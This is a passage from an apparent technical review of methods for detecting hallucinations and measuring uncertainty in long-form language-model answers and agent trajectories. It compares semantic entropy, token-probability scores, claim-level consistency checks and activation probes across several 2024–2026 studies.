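Not every study includes a length baseline yet. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets. It uses labels from a language-model judge and leaves out refusals, which avoids two of the problems above. But its text-only detectors are stated confidence and two consistency scores, and they don't include a length baseline.

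Methods can also score well through shortcuts other than length. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that a simple text-similarity baseline achieved near-perfect detection scores by exploiting how widely used test sets were built. Under controlled conditions, most of the established methods it tested performed near chance, and only two probes trained on internal activations consistently did better. For agents, the natural counterpart of the length baseline is the number of steps.

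## Token-probability and consistency scores on long text

Semantic entropy works only if some samples share a meaning, and long texts seldom do. One changed or missing claim is enough to put a new sample in its own group, because the texts then no longer entail each other. Suppose a biography has 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of recurring in a new sample. The chance that all 20 recur is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For a report with 100 such claims, the chance is about 0.6%.

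When five sampled biographies are grouped by meaning and each lands in its own group, semantic entropy reaches its maximum, ln 5. This happens whether the biographies give five different birth years or contain no errors and just mention different facts. Once most texts reach the maximum, the score can no longer rank them.

Token probabilities suffer instead from the length effects described earlier, with or without normalization.

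In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested several confidence scores on model-written biographies. Five models each wrote biographies of 500 people, plus ten further samples per person. A language model checked every claim against Wikipedia, and a biography's accuracy was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with accuracy.

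| Confidence score | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (reversed), whole text | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Length-normalized probability, whole text | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.47 | – |
| Similarity of samples (BERTScore), whole text | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Average of claim scores | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

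Semantic entropy remained somewhat informative, so the entailment model must have grouped some biographies despite their differences. Otherwise the score would always have been at its maximum and could not have correlated with anything. BERTScore did better, probably because it measures degrees of similarity and so does not get stuck at a maximum. On the two GPT models it nearly matched the average of claim scores, but it cannot show which of the 25 or so claims in each biography to check.

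### Splitting, scoring and combining

The usual adaptation splits the text into units, scores each unit, and combines the scores if the whole text needs a single score. Bouchard and colleagues compared the options for each step on the biographies and on 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains.

The first stage was tested on both sentences and single claims. The best claim-level score reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the model and dataset, while the best sentence-level score reached only 0.57 to 0.72. Part of the gap may come from the labels. A sentence with one false detail counts as wrong, so 72% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims were right but only 46% of its sentences were. The sentence-level test also included subjective statements, which the claim-level test left out.

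For the second stage, the simplest score checks whether each claim recurs in the other samples. A small entailment model estimates the probability that sample yⱼ entails claim c, and the score is the average over the m samples:

confidence(c) = (1/m) Σⱼ P(yⱼ entails c)

This avoids saturation because a sample that omits one claim can still support the other 19. A more complex method collects the claims from all the samples, links each claim to every sample that entails it, and gives high confidence to claims that are central in the resulting graph. A third method turns each claim into a question and measures how far the model's new answers agree. The compute requirements below follow from the paper's formulas for a text with 25 claims, ten samples, one question per claim, and six answers per question.

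| Claim score | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | Extra model calls | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence in samples | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 | 250 |
| Position in graph | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 | about 750 |
| Agreement of new answers | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 | 125 |

The simplest score was never more than 0.01 behind the best, so the graph's extra computation improved results very little. Using more than five samples also made a negligible difference. But most of the claim scores were poorly calibrated, with an ECE that rarely fell below 0.1. They are better suited to choosing which claims to check than to estimating how likely each one is to be true.

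At the third stage, a plain average predicted a text's accuracy best overall. Taking the minimum instead lowered the correlations by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. As in the summary benchmarks, the comparison favors averaging because a text's accuracy is itself an average.

Uncertainty-aware decoding uses the claim scores to delete the least confident claims, then has a model rewrite the text from the rest. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the less confident half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, that keeps about 45 true and 5 false ones and deletes about 27 true and 23 false ones. The edited text is much less complete, and readers can no longer see where the model was unsure.

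### Asking a question about each claim

The question-based score dates from 2024, when Farquhar and colleagues first applied semantic entropy to biographies. They split each biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, sampled new answers, and computed their semantic entropy. Each answer is short, so the samples can agree, as they can in short-answer tasks.

Bouchard and colleagues' version got weak results partly because it splits text into smaller claims. One of their claims is that Katherine Ryan was an actor. The natural question is what her profession was, but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model can give five different correct answers. Asking whether she was an actor avoids this but reveals the answer. If the unit is the whole sentence listing her professions, the question has one complete answer. Farquhar and colleagues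 used coarser claims and got better results, and in Bouchard and colleagues' own tests, questions about sentences worked better than questions about claims in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

Bakman and colleagues tested a wider range of short-answer methods in this way. They took 19, including token-probability scores, consistency scores, self-evaluation and probes, and applied each to single claims in three ways:

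- The naive way treats the claim as if it were the model's answer to the original question, such as "Who is George Orwell?"
- Question generation writes a new question that the claim answers, and scores the claim as the answer to it.
- Question-answer generation writes the same kind of question but lets the model answer it afresh. If the new answer a to question q agrees with claim c, the method scores the new answer. Otherwise the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty:

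uncertainty(c) = U(q, a) if a agrees with c, and ∞ if not

Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts by answering 50 questions from each of two datasets, one on biographies and the other, LongFact, on 38 varied topics. SAFE, the checker that uses web searches, supplied the labels. Question-answer generation generally worked best and the naive method worst. Writing five questions per claim and averaging the scores nearly always helped, and averaging worked better than taking the minimum or maximum.

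The methods still performed worse on long answers than on short ones, a drop that Bakman and colleagues call "non-negligible". On TriviaQA, which has short answers, the best single method had a PRR of 0.78 for Llama-3-8B and 0.77 for GPT-4o-mini. Among the long-answer datasets, PRR was lower on LongFact than on the biographies. Length is not the only possible cause of the drop, since the topics and the labelling procedure also changed. Small differences between the 19 methods mean little, because each dataset has 50 questions and the errors within each answer are linked.

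Questions worked well for Bakman and colleagues and poorly for Bouchard and colleagues, but the results are compatible. Bakman and colleagues compared ways of adapting short-answer methods, while Bouchard and colleagues compared questions with a direct search for the claim in other samples. The two question methods also differ, because Bouchard and colleagues compare the new answers only with one another. If a biography calls an engineer an architect and the model then answers "engineer" every time, the answers agree and the false claim gets high confidence. Question-answer generation would catch this error because the new answer contradicts the claim.

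### Setting a threshold on the wrong questions

To act on a score, a user has to choose a threshold above which an output needs checking, usually with the help of labelled examples. Bakman and colleagues tested whether such thresholds carry over to other kinds of question. For every target share of errors to catch, from none to all, they chose a threshold on 500 labelled examples. They then applied it to 1,000 test questions and measured how far the share of errors caught was from the target. The average gap is the average recall error. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA:

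| Score | Threshold from TriviaQA | From other factual questions | From mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Length-normalized probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

P(True) and semantic entropy were equally reliable when their thresholds were set on questions similar to the test questions. When the thresholds were set on mathematics problems instead, P(True) missed its target by an average of 25 percentage points and semantic entropy by seven. Semantic entropy was one of three methods whose error stayed below 0.08 in every TriviaQA test with both models.

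The experiment shows that a change of subject alone can make a threshold unreliable. All of its questions have a single final answer, so it does not test how a threshold set on short answers works on reports. Whole-text semantic entropy would probably lose its advantage on reports, because long texts push its values towards the maximum. A threshold that separates good from bad trivia answers would then flag almost every report.

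### One final answer after long reasoning

A long output may contain few claims. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answering science and mathematics questions. The models reasoned at length, but each response ended in one answer that a program could check, either a number or a verdict on one multiple-choice option. They sampled ten responses per prompt and tested the calibration of four scores.

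Only answer frequency, the share of the ten responses that reach the same final answer, was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values, and in ordinary instruction-tuned models it had no meaningful relation to correctness. Some reasoning models, notably OpenAI's gpt-oss family, did a little better. In several models, P(True) was close to 1 for most answers, right or wrong.

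The fourth score, claim-conditioned probability, compares the probability of alternatives to each token that keep the meaning with that of alternatives that change it. This should remove uncertainty about wording. Müller and colleagues multiplied the token scores, and the product approached zero as responses got longer. Even if every token scores 0.99, the product over 500 tokens is 0.007.

Answer frequency did well here, but it ignores the reasoning and compares only the final answers, which are short enough to match exactly. Reports don't have such answers. This is still a short-answer test, even though the model writes a long text before answering. This evidence supports using consistency scores whenever an output leads to one checkable result, but not for comparing whole reports.

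### Long answers with exact labels

In most tests on long text, a language model labels the claims, so errors in the labels could explain why scores seem to rank claims poorly. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) removes this possibility with a benchmark called SALT. A program generates problems that each have exactly one correct long answer, so it can mark every number, letter or word as right or wrong. The tasks are multiplying matrices (in two ways), predicting the output of Python code, deducing truth values, replacing each letter in a DNA sequence with its partner, and listing all the words of one kind in a passage. The answers contain about 55,000 such units, and the paper tests more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

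Ranking remained weak even with exact labels. For many models, the AUROC for units within one answer was only 0.45 to 0.7. Random labelling errors alone could not have caused a result this poor. With equal numbers of right and wrong units, mislabelling 10% of them at random would change an AUROC of 0.75 by only 0.05, according to both Amit and colleagues and Santilli and colleagues' formula. In the worst case, where the errors affected the most damaging units, the change would be 0.20.

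Without the restriction to units within one answer, a score can do well by separating reliable answers from unreliable ones. Bakman and colleagues, for example, pool the claims from all answers, and biographies of obscure people are less reliable than those of celebrities. As in the example with short and long answers, a score that gives every claim in a biography the same confidence can then reach a respectable AUROC overall, although it is no better than guessing within each biography.

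SALT's labels are exact but strict. A program compares each unit with the correct unit at the same position. If a model skips one letter of a DNA sequence, nearly all the following letters are out of place, and most count as wrong even if the model converted each one correctly. Token probabilities could not be expected to reveal this at every later letter. Amit and colleagues found that aligning the sequences first raised measured accuracy, especially on the logic problems, but they kept the strict rule because a correct number in the wrong place is often still an error. Some of the weak ranking may therefore come from shifted answers.

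Token-probability scores significantly outperformed stated confidence and P(True). Of the scores tested, the sum of a unit's log probabilities ranked units best. Part of its advantage may come from length, because a number with more digits has more tokens, which lowers the sum, and is probably harder to get right.

Calibration also got worse within an answer. For the average token probability, ECE rose from roughly 0.2 near the beginning to more than 0.5 near the end. Using labelled examples to convert the scores into probabilities kept ECE much lower. But the conversion that calibrated best sorts scores into a few bins, and it made the ranking worse.

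### Where the two benchmarks disagree

Müller and colleagues and Amit and colleagues agree that asking a model about its confidence works poorly, but they seem to disagree about token probabilities. Summing log probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the same operation ruined claim-conditioned probability in one study and ranked best in the other. The results differ mainly because a unit in SALT has a handful of tokens, while a reasoned response has hundreds. A product close to zero is also useless as a probability, but it can still put units in the right order.

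The studies also differ on the effect of reasoning. Müller and colleagues found that the token probabilities of the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models were better calibrated, apparently because these models weigh several options before choosing. Amit and colleagues also found better calibration, but higher accuracy explained all of the improvement, and the scores became worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The size of that decline is unclear, because their main text reports a 23.3% fall in AUROC, while an appendix gives a median fall of about 5% for reasoning models, or 12% when the prompt also asked them to reason step by step.

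Neither study can settle whether sampling beats token probabilities on long answers. Müller and colleagues found that answer frequency, which requires sampling, performed best, but Amit and colleagues tested no sampling methods.

SALT also seems to conflict with Bouchard and colleagues on how finely to divide a text. In SALT, scores ranked whole lines better than single units, while Bouchard and colleagues got better results for claims than for sentences. This may be because they used different kinds of score. Scoring a whole line pools many noisy token probabilities. In a consistency check, a longer unit is harder to match because every part of it has to recur in the other samples. The best unit size therefore probably depends on the score, and a result for one family of scores should not decide how to split texts for another.

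Results on short answers partly carried over to SALT. Amit and colleagues ranked the token-probability scores by AUROC on SALT and on AIME, a mathematics competition with short numerical answers. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.68 for whole lines and a weaker one for single units. SALT's ranking also agreed less with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. A token-probability score chosen on short mathematics problems may therefore also work well on long calculations, but there is little reason to expect it to find the exact wrong number.

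### Early errors cause later ones

Amit and colleagues also tested whether mistakes lead to further mistakes. In the DNA task, each letter depends only on the matching input letter, so an earlier error should not affect later letters. They added or corrected errors in what a model had already written, then had it write the next letter again. Adding errors lowered the probability that the next letter was correct by 0.23 on average, and correcting errors raised it by 0.12. The share of errors in the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters.

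Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer alone, but 95% of that drop came within the first 67 letters. Beyond that, longer answers keep getting less accurate mainly because they accumulate errors. This matters for uncertainty scores because a model computes each token's probability given the preceding text, including any errors. After a false statement, the most probable continuation may also be false.

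*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) shows how this makes a consistency score misleading. Llama 3.3 described Rory Byrne, an engineer who designs racing cars, as an Irish architect, and invented a firm, a landmark tower and two awards to match. Three of its five biographies supported the claim that he was an architect, so a recurrence score gives that claim a confidence of 0.6. When asked only for his profession, without the biography in its context, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

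IUQ adds such questions to the recurrence score. For each claim, the model writes up to three questions, answers each several times, and estimates how far the answers contradict the biography up to that point. Faithfulness F is 1 minus the average contradiction. For the architect claim, the contradictions were 0.5, 1 and 1, so F is 0.17. Each claim then inherits part of the doubt about the claims before it:

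W(cᵢ) = Σⱼ (1 − F(cⱼ)) · e^(−λ(i − j)), summed over j = 1, …, i

The second claim, about Byrne's work on green buildings, had an F of 0.40. If λ is 1, its weight W is 0.60 plus 0.37 × 0.83, or about 0.91. The last step, as printed in the paper, multiplies W by the share of samples that support the claim, which would make a well-supported claim more uncertain than a poorly supported one. In the worked example, better support lowers uncertainty, so the printed formula probably leaves out a reversal.

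Fan and colleagues tested the method on 50 biographies and 50 LongFact topics, using GPT-4o to judge each claim against Wikipedia. The AUROC values are averages over six models, or over five for the two token-probability scores, which cannot be computed for GPT-4o.

| Score for each claim | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.65 | 0.53 |
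| Recurrence in samples | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Position in graph | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| IUQ | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Token-probability scores performed close to chance on LongFact, even though Fan and colleagues computed them only from the tokens in each claim. Splitting the text into claims therefore helps consistency scores far more than token-probability scores. The recurrence score for GPT-4o's biographies was 0.73, close to the 0.72 that Bouchard and colleagues measured, which makes both results more credible.

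IUQ's advantage over the recurrence score is small, ranging from almost nothing to about five points, and on GPT-4o's biographies IUQ matched the graph method. A variant that compared the new answers with later claims instead of earlier ones kept about two fifths of the average gain on biographies. So the effect of false beginnings explains only part of the improvement, and the rest comes simply from asking extra questions.

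IUQ requires a lot of computation. Fan and colleagues report that it uses 47.3% more tokens than the graph method, but their total for the graph method includes labelling the claims as true or false, which is needed only in an experiment. Without that stage, the increase is about 81%. IUQ then processes about 254,000 tokens per topic to score five texts that took about 1,300 tokens to produce. More than half of those tokens are used by a large model to check whether the samples support each claim. Bouchard and colleagues used a small entailment model for this check.

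Like other consistency scores, IUQ would still miss an error that the model repeats every time it is asked.

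## Stated confidence and internal probes: the same facts in short and long answers

Asking a model about the same facts in short and long answers helps to separate the effect of length from that of the topic.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 questions that each have one indisputable answer. They name its restriction to short answers as a main limitation, and leave open whether models that answer such questions accurately also write accurate long texts. When they asked models to state their confidence in each short answer as a percentage, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, although the models consistently overstated their accuracy. This result may not hold for a paragraph that combines several facts.

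### Five facts, asked separately and together

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) uses 600 sets of five short questions built from Wikipedia articles, half of them popular and half obscure. Each set also has a long question that asks for all five facts at once. For the Punic Wars, it asks when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted in total, which powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was, and what he crossed Italy with. Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered the short and long questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their answers with references.

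Most models got 30% to 50% of the facts right in either format, and all but the two smallest did better on the short questions. For nearly every model, 73% to 78% of the facts received the same label in both formats, so about a quarter were right in one format and wrong in the other.

Labelling errors probably account for part of that quarter. Gemini's labels matched a human annotator's on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones. If its errors in the two formats are independent, the true share of differing facts is about 17%. Some of the remaining differences may have little to do with length, because when a model has only partly learned a fact, rewording the short question might also change its answer. The study does not measure how often that happens.

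Even so, the difference limits how well a score validated on short answers can work on long ones. Suppose a model gets 45% of facts right in short answers and 40% in long ones, and the correctness labels differ for 25% of the facts. Then 30% are right in both formats, 15% only in the short one and 10% only in the long one. A score that perfectly separated right from wrong short answers would have an AUROC of 0.75 on the long answers, or 0.83 if the labels differed for 17%. Question-answer generation can do better because it also compares the new answer with the original claim.

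Accuracy in the long answers fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of handling several requests at once. But they don't report shuffling the questions, and the language model that wrote them may have started with the best-known facts. Breaking down accuracy on the short questions by the same positions would help to settle this, because a decline there too would mean that the later facts are harder.

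Right and wrong answers also came in runs. After four right answers in a row, the next was right 57% of the time, and after three wrong answers in a row, only 24% of the time. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues conclude that successes and errors reinforce themselves, but differences between topics could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gets facts right 60% of the time on half of the topics and 20% of the time on the other half, and its answers don't influence each other. After four right answers, the topic is almost certainly one of the 60% topics, so the next answer is right about 60% of the time. After three wrong answers, the next is right about 24% of the time. The DNA experiment by Amit and colleagues is better evidence that errors cause errors, because they changed the earlier text while keeping the task the same.

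Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also measured which parts of the network contributed most to each answer, using 240 facts and four small models. The parts that mattered most for the short and long answers overlapped more when both answers were right than when only one was. The difference was modest, but it suggests that a model may retrieve a fact differently when writing a longer text. A probe trained on activations from short answers may then miss the relevant pattern in long ones.

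### Admitting uncertainty

A model can also write that it is unsure. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this for unknown facts. Its questions cover 1,066 people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. For example, one long prompt asks for a paragraph about the film *V for Vendetta* that includes its running time, original language, production designer and other details. A separate short question asks for each detail. Both kinds of prompt tell the model to express uncertainty where it is unsure. A fact counts as unknown to a model if the model fails to give it in five attempts at the short question.

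The ten models tested rarely admitted ignorance in either format, expressing uncertainty about at most 6.0% of unknown facts in long answers and 5.4% in short ones. So length was not the main obstacle at first, but it mattered once Yang and colleagues tried to correct the problem.

They trained two small models to express uncertainty, using short trivia answers, long answers, or a mixture with 70% long answers. Each training set was the same size. The table shows how often each model then flagged unknown facts as uncertain and how often it still got known facts right.

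| Model | Training | Unknown flagged, short answers | Unknown flagged, long answers | Known right, short answers | Known right, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 2.4% | 1.1% | 89.2% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Short | 38.6% | 13.4% | 79.5% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Mixed | 38.1% | 34.2% | 79.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Long | 71.3% | 40.7% | 61.0% | 57.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 3.5% | 2.2% | 89.7% | 78.9% |
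| Mistral-7B | Short | 45.8% | 10.8% | 77.0% | 79.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Mixed | 28.1% | 43.1% | 81.9% | 61.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Long | 58.1% | 37.8% | 62.7% | 62.2% |

In long answers, training on short answers produced only about a third of the gain that training on long answers did in Llama, and about a quarter in Mistral. In short answers, training on long answers raised the share of flagged facts even more than training on short answers did, but it also made both models much worse at stating what they knew. A fact is handled well if the model knows it and gets it right, or doesn't know it and says so. By that measure, the share of facts handled well in long answers never rose by more than seven percentage points.

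The short and long training examples differed in topic as well as length. The short examples came from TriviaQA, while some of the long ones were biographies, which were also one of the five subjects in the test. Training on long examples may have worked better partly because of this overlap.

Prompting Llama with example answers, some with expressions of uncertainty and some without, made it far too cautious in short answers but left it far too confident in long ones. In short answers, it flagged 92.1% of unknown facts but got only 13.9% of known facts right. In long answers, with the corresponding prompt, it flagged 11.4% of unknown facts and got 75.8% of known facts right.

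Yang and colleagues also sorted facts into four categories according to how the model expressed them:

- C-C: certain in both the short and the long answer.
- U-U: uncertain in both.
- U-C: uncertain in the short answer, certain in the long one.
- C-U: certain in the short answer, uncertain in the long one.

These definitions follow the caption of the paper's chart. One sentence in the discussion reverses the meaning of U-C, but the caption matches the paper's finding that models express uncertainty more often in short answers. Before training, 91.8% of facts were C-C in Llama and 84.5% in Mistral, and fewer than 1% were U-U in either model.

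According to the chart, after training on short answers, Llama expressed uncertainty about 43.5% of facts in long answers, while Mistral did so for only 0.6%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two models differ in how well they generalize from short answers to long ones. But the chart conflicts with the table above, which, combined with the paper's other measures, implies rates of roughly 11% for Llama and 10% for Mistral. The difference between the models is therefore doubtful, and the table suggests that the training carried over to long answers to a limited extent in both.

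### Reading doubt from activations

A model's activations may contain signs of error that the model does not put into words. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag false names, dates, citations and similar details as a model writes them.

To create the labels, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out such details in long answers and search the web for evidence on each. A detail counted as hallucinated if Claude found it wrong or could not verify it. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. The researchers also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of them but also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

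The simplest probe is a linear classifier. It turns the activations hᵢ at token i into a probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated detail:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The score for a detail is the highest pᵢ among its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. Training a LoRA probe also sets a small number of extra weights inside the language model, which improves detection but can change what the model writes.

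The table gives AUROC on short trivia answers, long answers to LongFact questions, and long answers to medical questions from HealthBench, which the probes had not seen in training.

| Score | 8B model, TriviaQA | 8B model, LongFact | 8B model, HealthBench | 70B model, TriviaQA | 70B model, LongFact | 70B model, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
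| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| LoRA probe | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

All the scores did worse on long answers, but the probes declined less. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the TriviaQA test was unusually easy. It included only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five, which excluded those it answered correctly only some of the time.

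Asking the model to check its own answer worked much worse on long answers than on short ones. Obeso and colleagues pointed the model to a sentence in its answer and asked whether that sentence contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training the models for this task barely helped.

The probes' lead over semantic entropy is probably somewhat inflated. Claude labelled both the training data and the long test answers, so a probe can score higher by learning Claude's labelling habits. If Claude often rejects true but obscure details because it can't verify them, a probe can match those labels just by detecting obscurity. Semantic entropy doesn't use the labels, so it can't benefit in this way. It was also at a disadvantage because it compared ten continuations of the text just before each detail, and several different continuations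 may all be true.

The labels for mathematics problems depend on the final answer, so the results there don't rely on the shared annotator. The linear probe scored 0.86 against 0.79 for semantic entropy in the larger model, but both scored about 0.85 in the smaller one. The probes had no training in mathematics, so these results also suggest that they detect more than false names and dates.

Even the best probes miss many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported details, the LoRA probes caught 68% of the smaller model's hallucinated details on LongFact and 72% of the larger model's. Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop the larger model from answering SimpleQA questions when the probe's score rose too high. Accuracy on the remaining answers improved, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

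### Choosing training data

Long answers are expensive to label, but probes trained on trivia questions instead did worse on long text when Obeso and colleagues tested linear probes on the 8-billion-parameter model. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 AUROC below those trained on long text, however much training data they had. That would put them at roughly 0.75, about the same as perplexity, which requires no training. Transfer in the other direction worked better, with probes trained only on long text coming within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on short answers when both were tested on short answers.

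Yang and colleagues found the same asymmetry when training models to express uncertainty. It is plausible because long texts contain simple facts like those in trivia answers, but also facts that follow other facts or earlier errors. If the asymmetry holds generally, developers who need a detector for both formats should spend most of their labelling budget on long text, and a good result on short answers would be weak evidence that the same detector works on reports.

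The gap may also reflect the number of labels used in training. Each long answer supplies many labelled details, rather than the one in a trivia answer, so training on the same number of long answers provides more labels. Adding more trivia answers did not close the gap, however, which suggests that the kind of example matters too. Another possible explanation is that the long questions cover subjects such as law and medicine in more depth than trivia does.

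Developers may not need to label long answers for every new model. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B trained on labelled answers written by Llama-3.1-8B came within 0.02 AUROC of one trained on Mistral's own answers.

A probe can do worse on a new dataset even when all the answers are short. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes on TriviaQA with three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. For Gemma-2-2b, an ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.77 on TriviaQA to 0.54 on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. So when a probe does worse on long text, length may not be the cause.

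Bhandari and colleagues suspected that ordinary probes learn shortcuts such as answer length. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) raises a similar concern about reasoning, where length, answer form and problem difficulty all help predict correctness. To block such shortcuts, Bhandari and colleagues added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to judge whether that verdict was right. Correct and incorrect answers each received both verdicts equally often, so answer length alone could not predict whether the verdict was right.

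With this change, Gemma's probe scored 0.76 on TriviaQA and 0.65 on PopQA. Across the three models, the new probes beat ordinary ones in five of six tests on unfamiliar datasets. The two kinds of probe read activations at different tokens, so removing shortcuts may not explain the whole gain. The method might also help probes trained on short answers work on long ones, but Bhandari and colleagues tested only short answers.

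### From factual questions to an agent's actions

Lin and colleagues found no study testing whether probes trained on factual questions can predict correct actions in long tool-use trajectories. They describe this as a research gap, not as evidence that such transfer is impossible. As of November 2026, no such test appears to have been published.

The transfer is doubtful because wrong answers and wrong actions can have different causes. A wrong trivia answer usually means the model failed to recall a fact, but an agent may choose a wrong action because it misunderstood the user or because a tool returned outdated information. A probe trained to recognize failed recall may detect neither of these problems.

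Probes trained directly on tool use work in simple settings. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) studied single tool calls, each made in response to one request. The probes had an AUROC above 0.80 for most of the models. Probes trained on some types of error, such as a wrong value, often exceeded 0.75 on other types, such as an invented tool name. This suggests that different kinds of wrong call leave a common trace in the activations, but it isn't evidence that wrong trivia answers leave the same trace. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) instead used a probe to predict whether the model needs a tool at all.

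*Doomed from the Start* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an agent would eventually fail at a longer task. In TextCraft, a crafting game, two models' probes had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after the first round. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the AUROC of one model's probe rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. But such a probe's score might reflect only how hard the task is, which would not help a user choose between two attempts at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this problem by scoring probes within tasks and comparing them with a baseline that uses only length.

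The missing test would be straightforward with an open model. Researchers could train a probe on TriviaQA and apply it to every tool call in a set of long trajectories. They could then compare this probe with perplexity, the step number and a probe trained on tool calls, and score all four within tasks.

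## Tool-using agents: applying single-answer scores to whole trajectories

Chatbot researchers faced an earlier version of this problem. Most automatic metrics for conversation rate a single reply in light of the turns before it, but users care about the whole conversation. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compared 23 metrics with human ratings. USR, a metric for single replies, had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the ratings on one set of replies, but only 0.06 on whole conversations from another collection, FED. Much of that drop comes from the change of data, because USR reached only 0.12 on single replies from FED. DynaEval, a model trained to tell real conversations from altered ones, did better on whole FED conversations (0.55) than on the first set of replies (0.16), but it reached only 0.10 on conversations from a third collection.

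Combined scores for single replies matched human ratings of whole conversations less closely than the DynaEval metric did. In *DynaEval*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) scored every reply in the 124 FED conversations with USR and combined the scores in four ways. The correlation with the overall human rating was 0.29 for the mean, 0.21 for the product, 0.17 for the sum and 0.09 for the maximum, compared with 0.48 for DynaEval. Human ratings of single turns are also an imperfect guide. In *What is wrong with you?* (2022), their average had a correlation of 0.48 with other people's ratings of the whole conversation, though disagreement between raters explains some of the mismatch.

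### What changes when the model acts

Oh and colleagues describe an agent's trajectory as a chain of actions A and observations O, where an observation is whatever comes back from a tool or a user. The environment state E holds the record so far and the database behind the tools. With entropy as the measure of uncertainty U, the total over T turns is

U(trajectory) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σᵢ [U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)], summed over i = 1, …, T

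The first term covers the task and the user's opening request. The two terms inside the brackets are the agent's uncertainty about what to do and the uncertainty about what response it will get. Most methods for single answers measure only U(A₁ | O₀), the uncertainty of one answer given one question.

The observation terms are hard to estimate because the agent's model doesn't produce the observations. It can compute a probability for a customer's message, but that probability measures how likely the agent would have been to write the message itself. Oh et al. checked this in a simulation where a second language model played the customer, which gave them the customer's true token probabilities. The agent's estimates differed markedly from the true values. A separate model instructed to predict the next message came closer in many cases.

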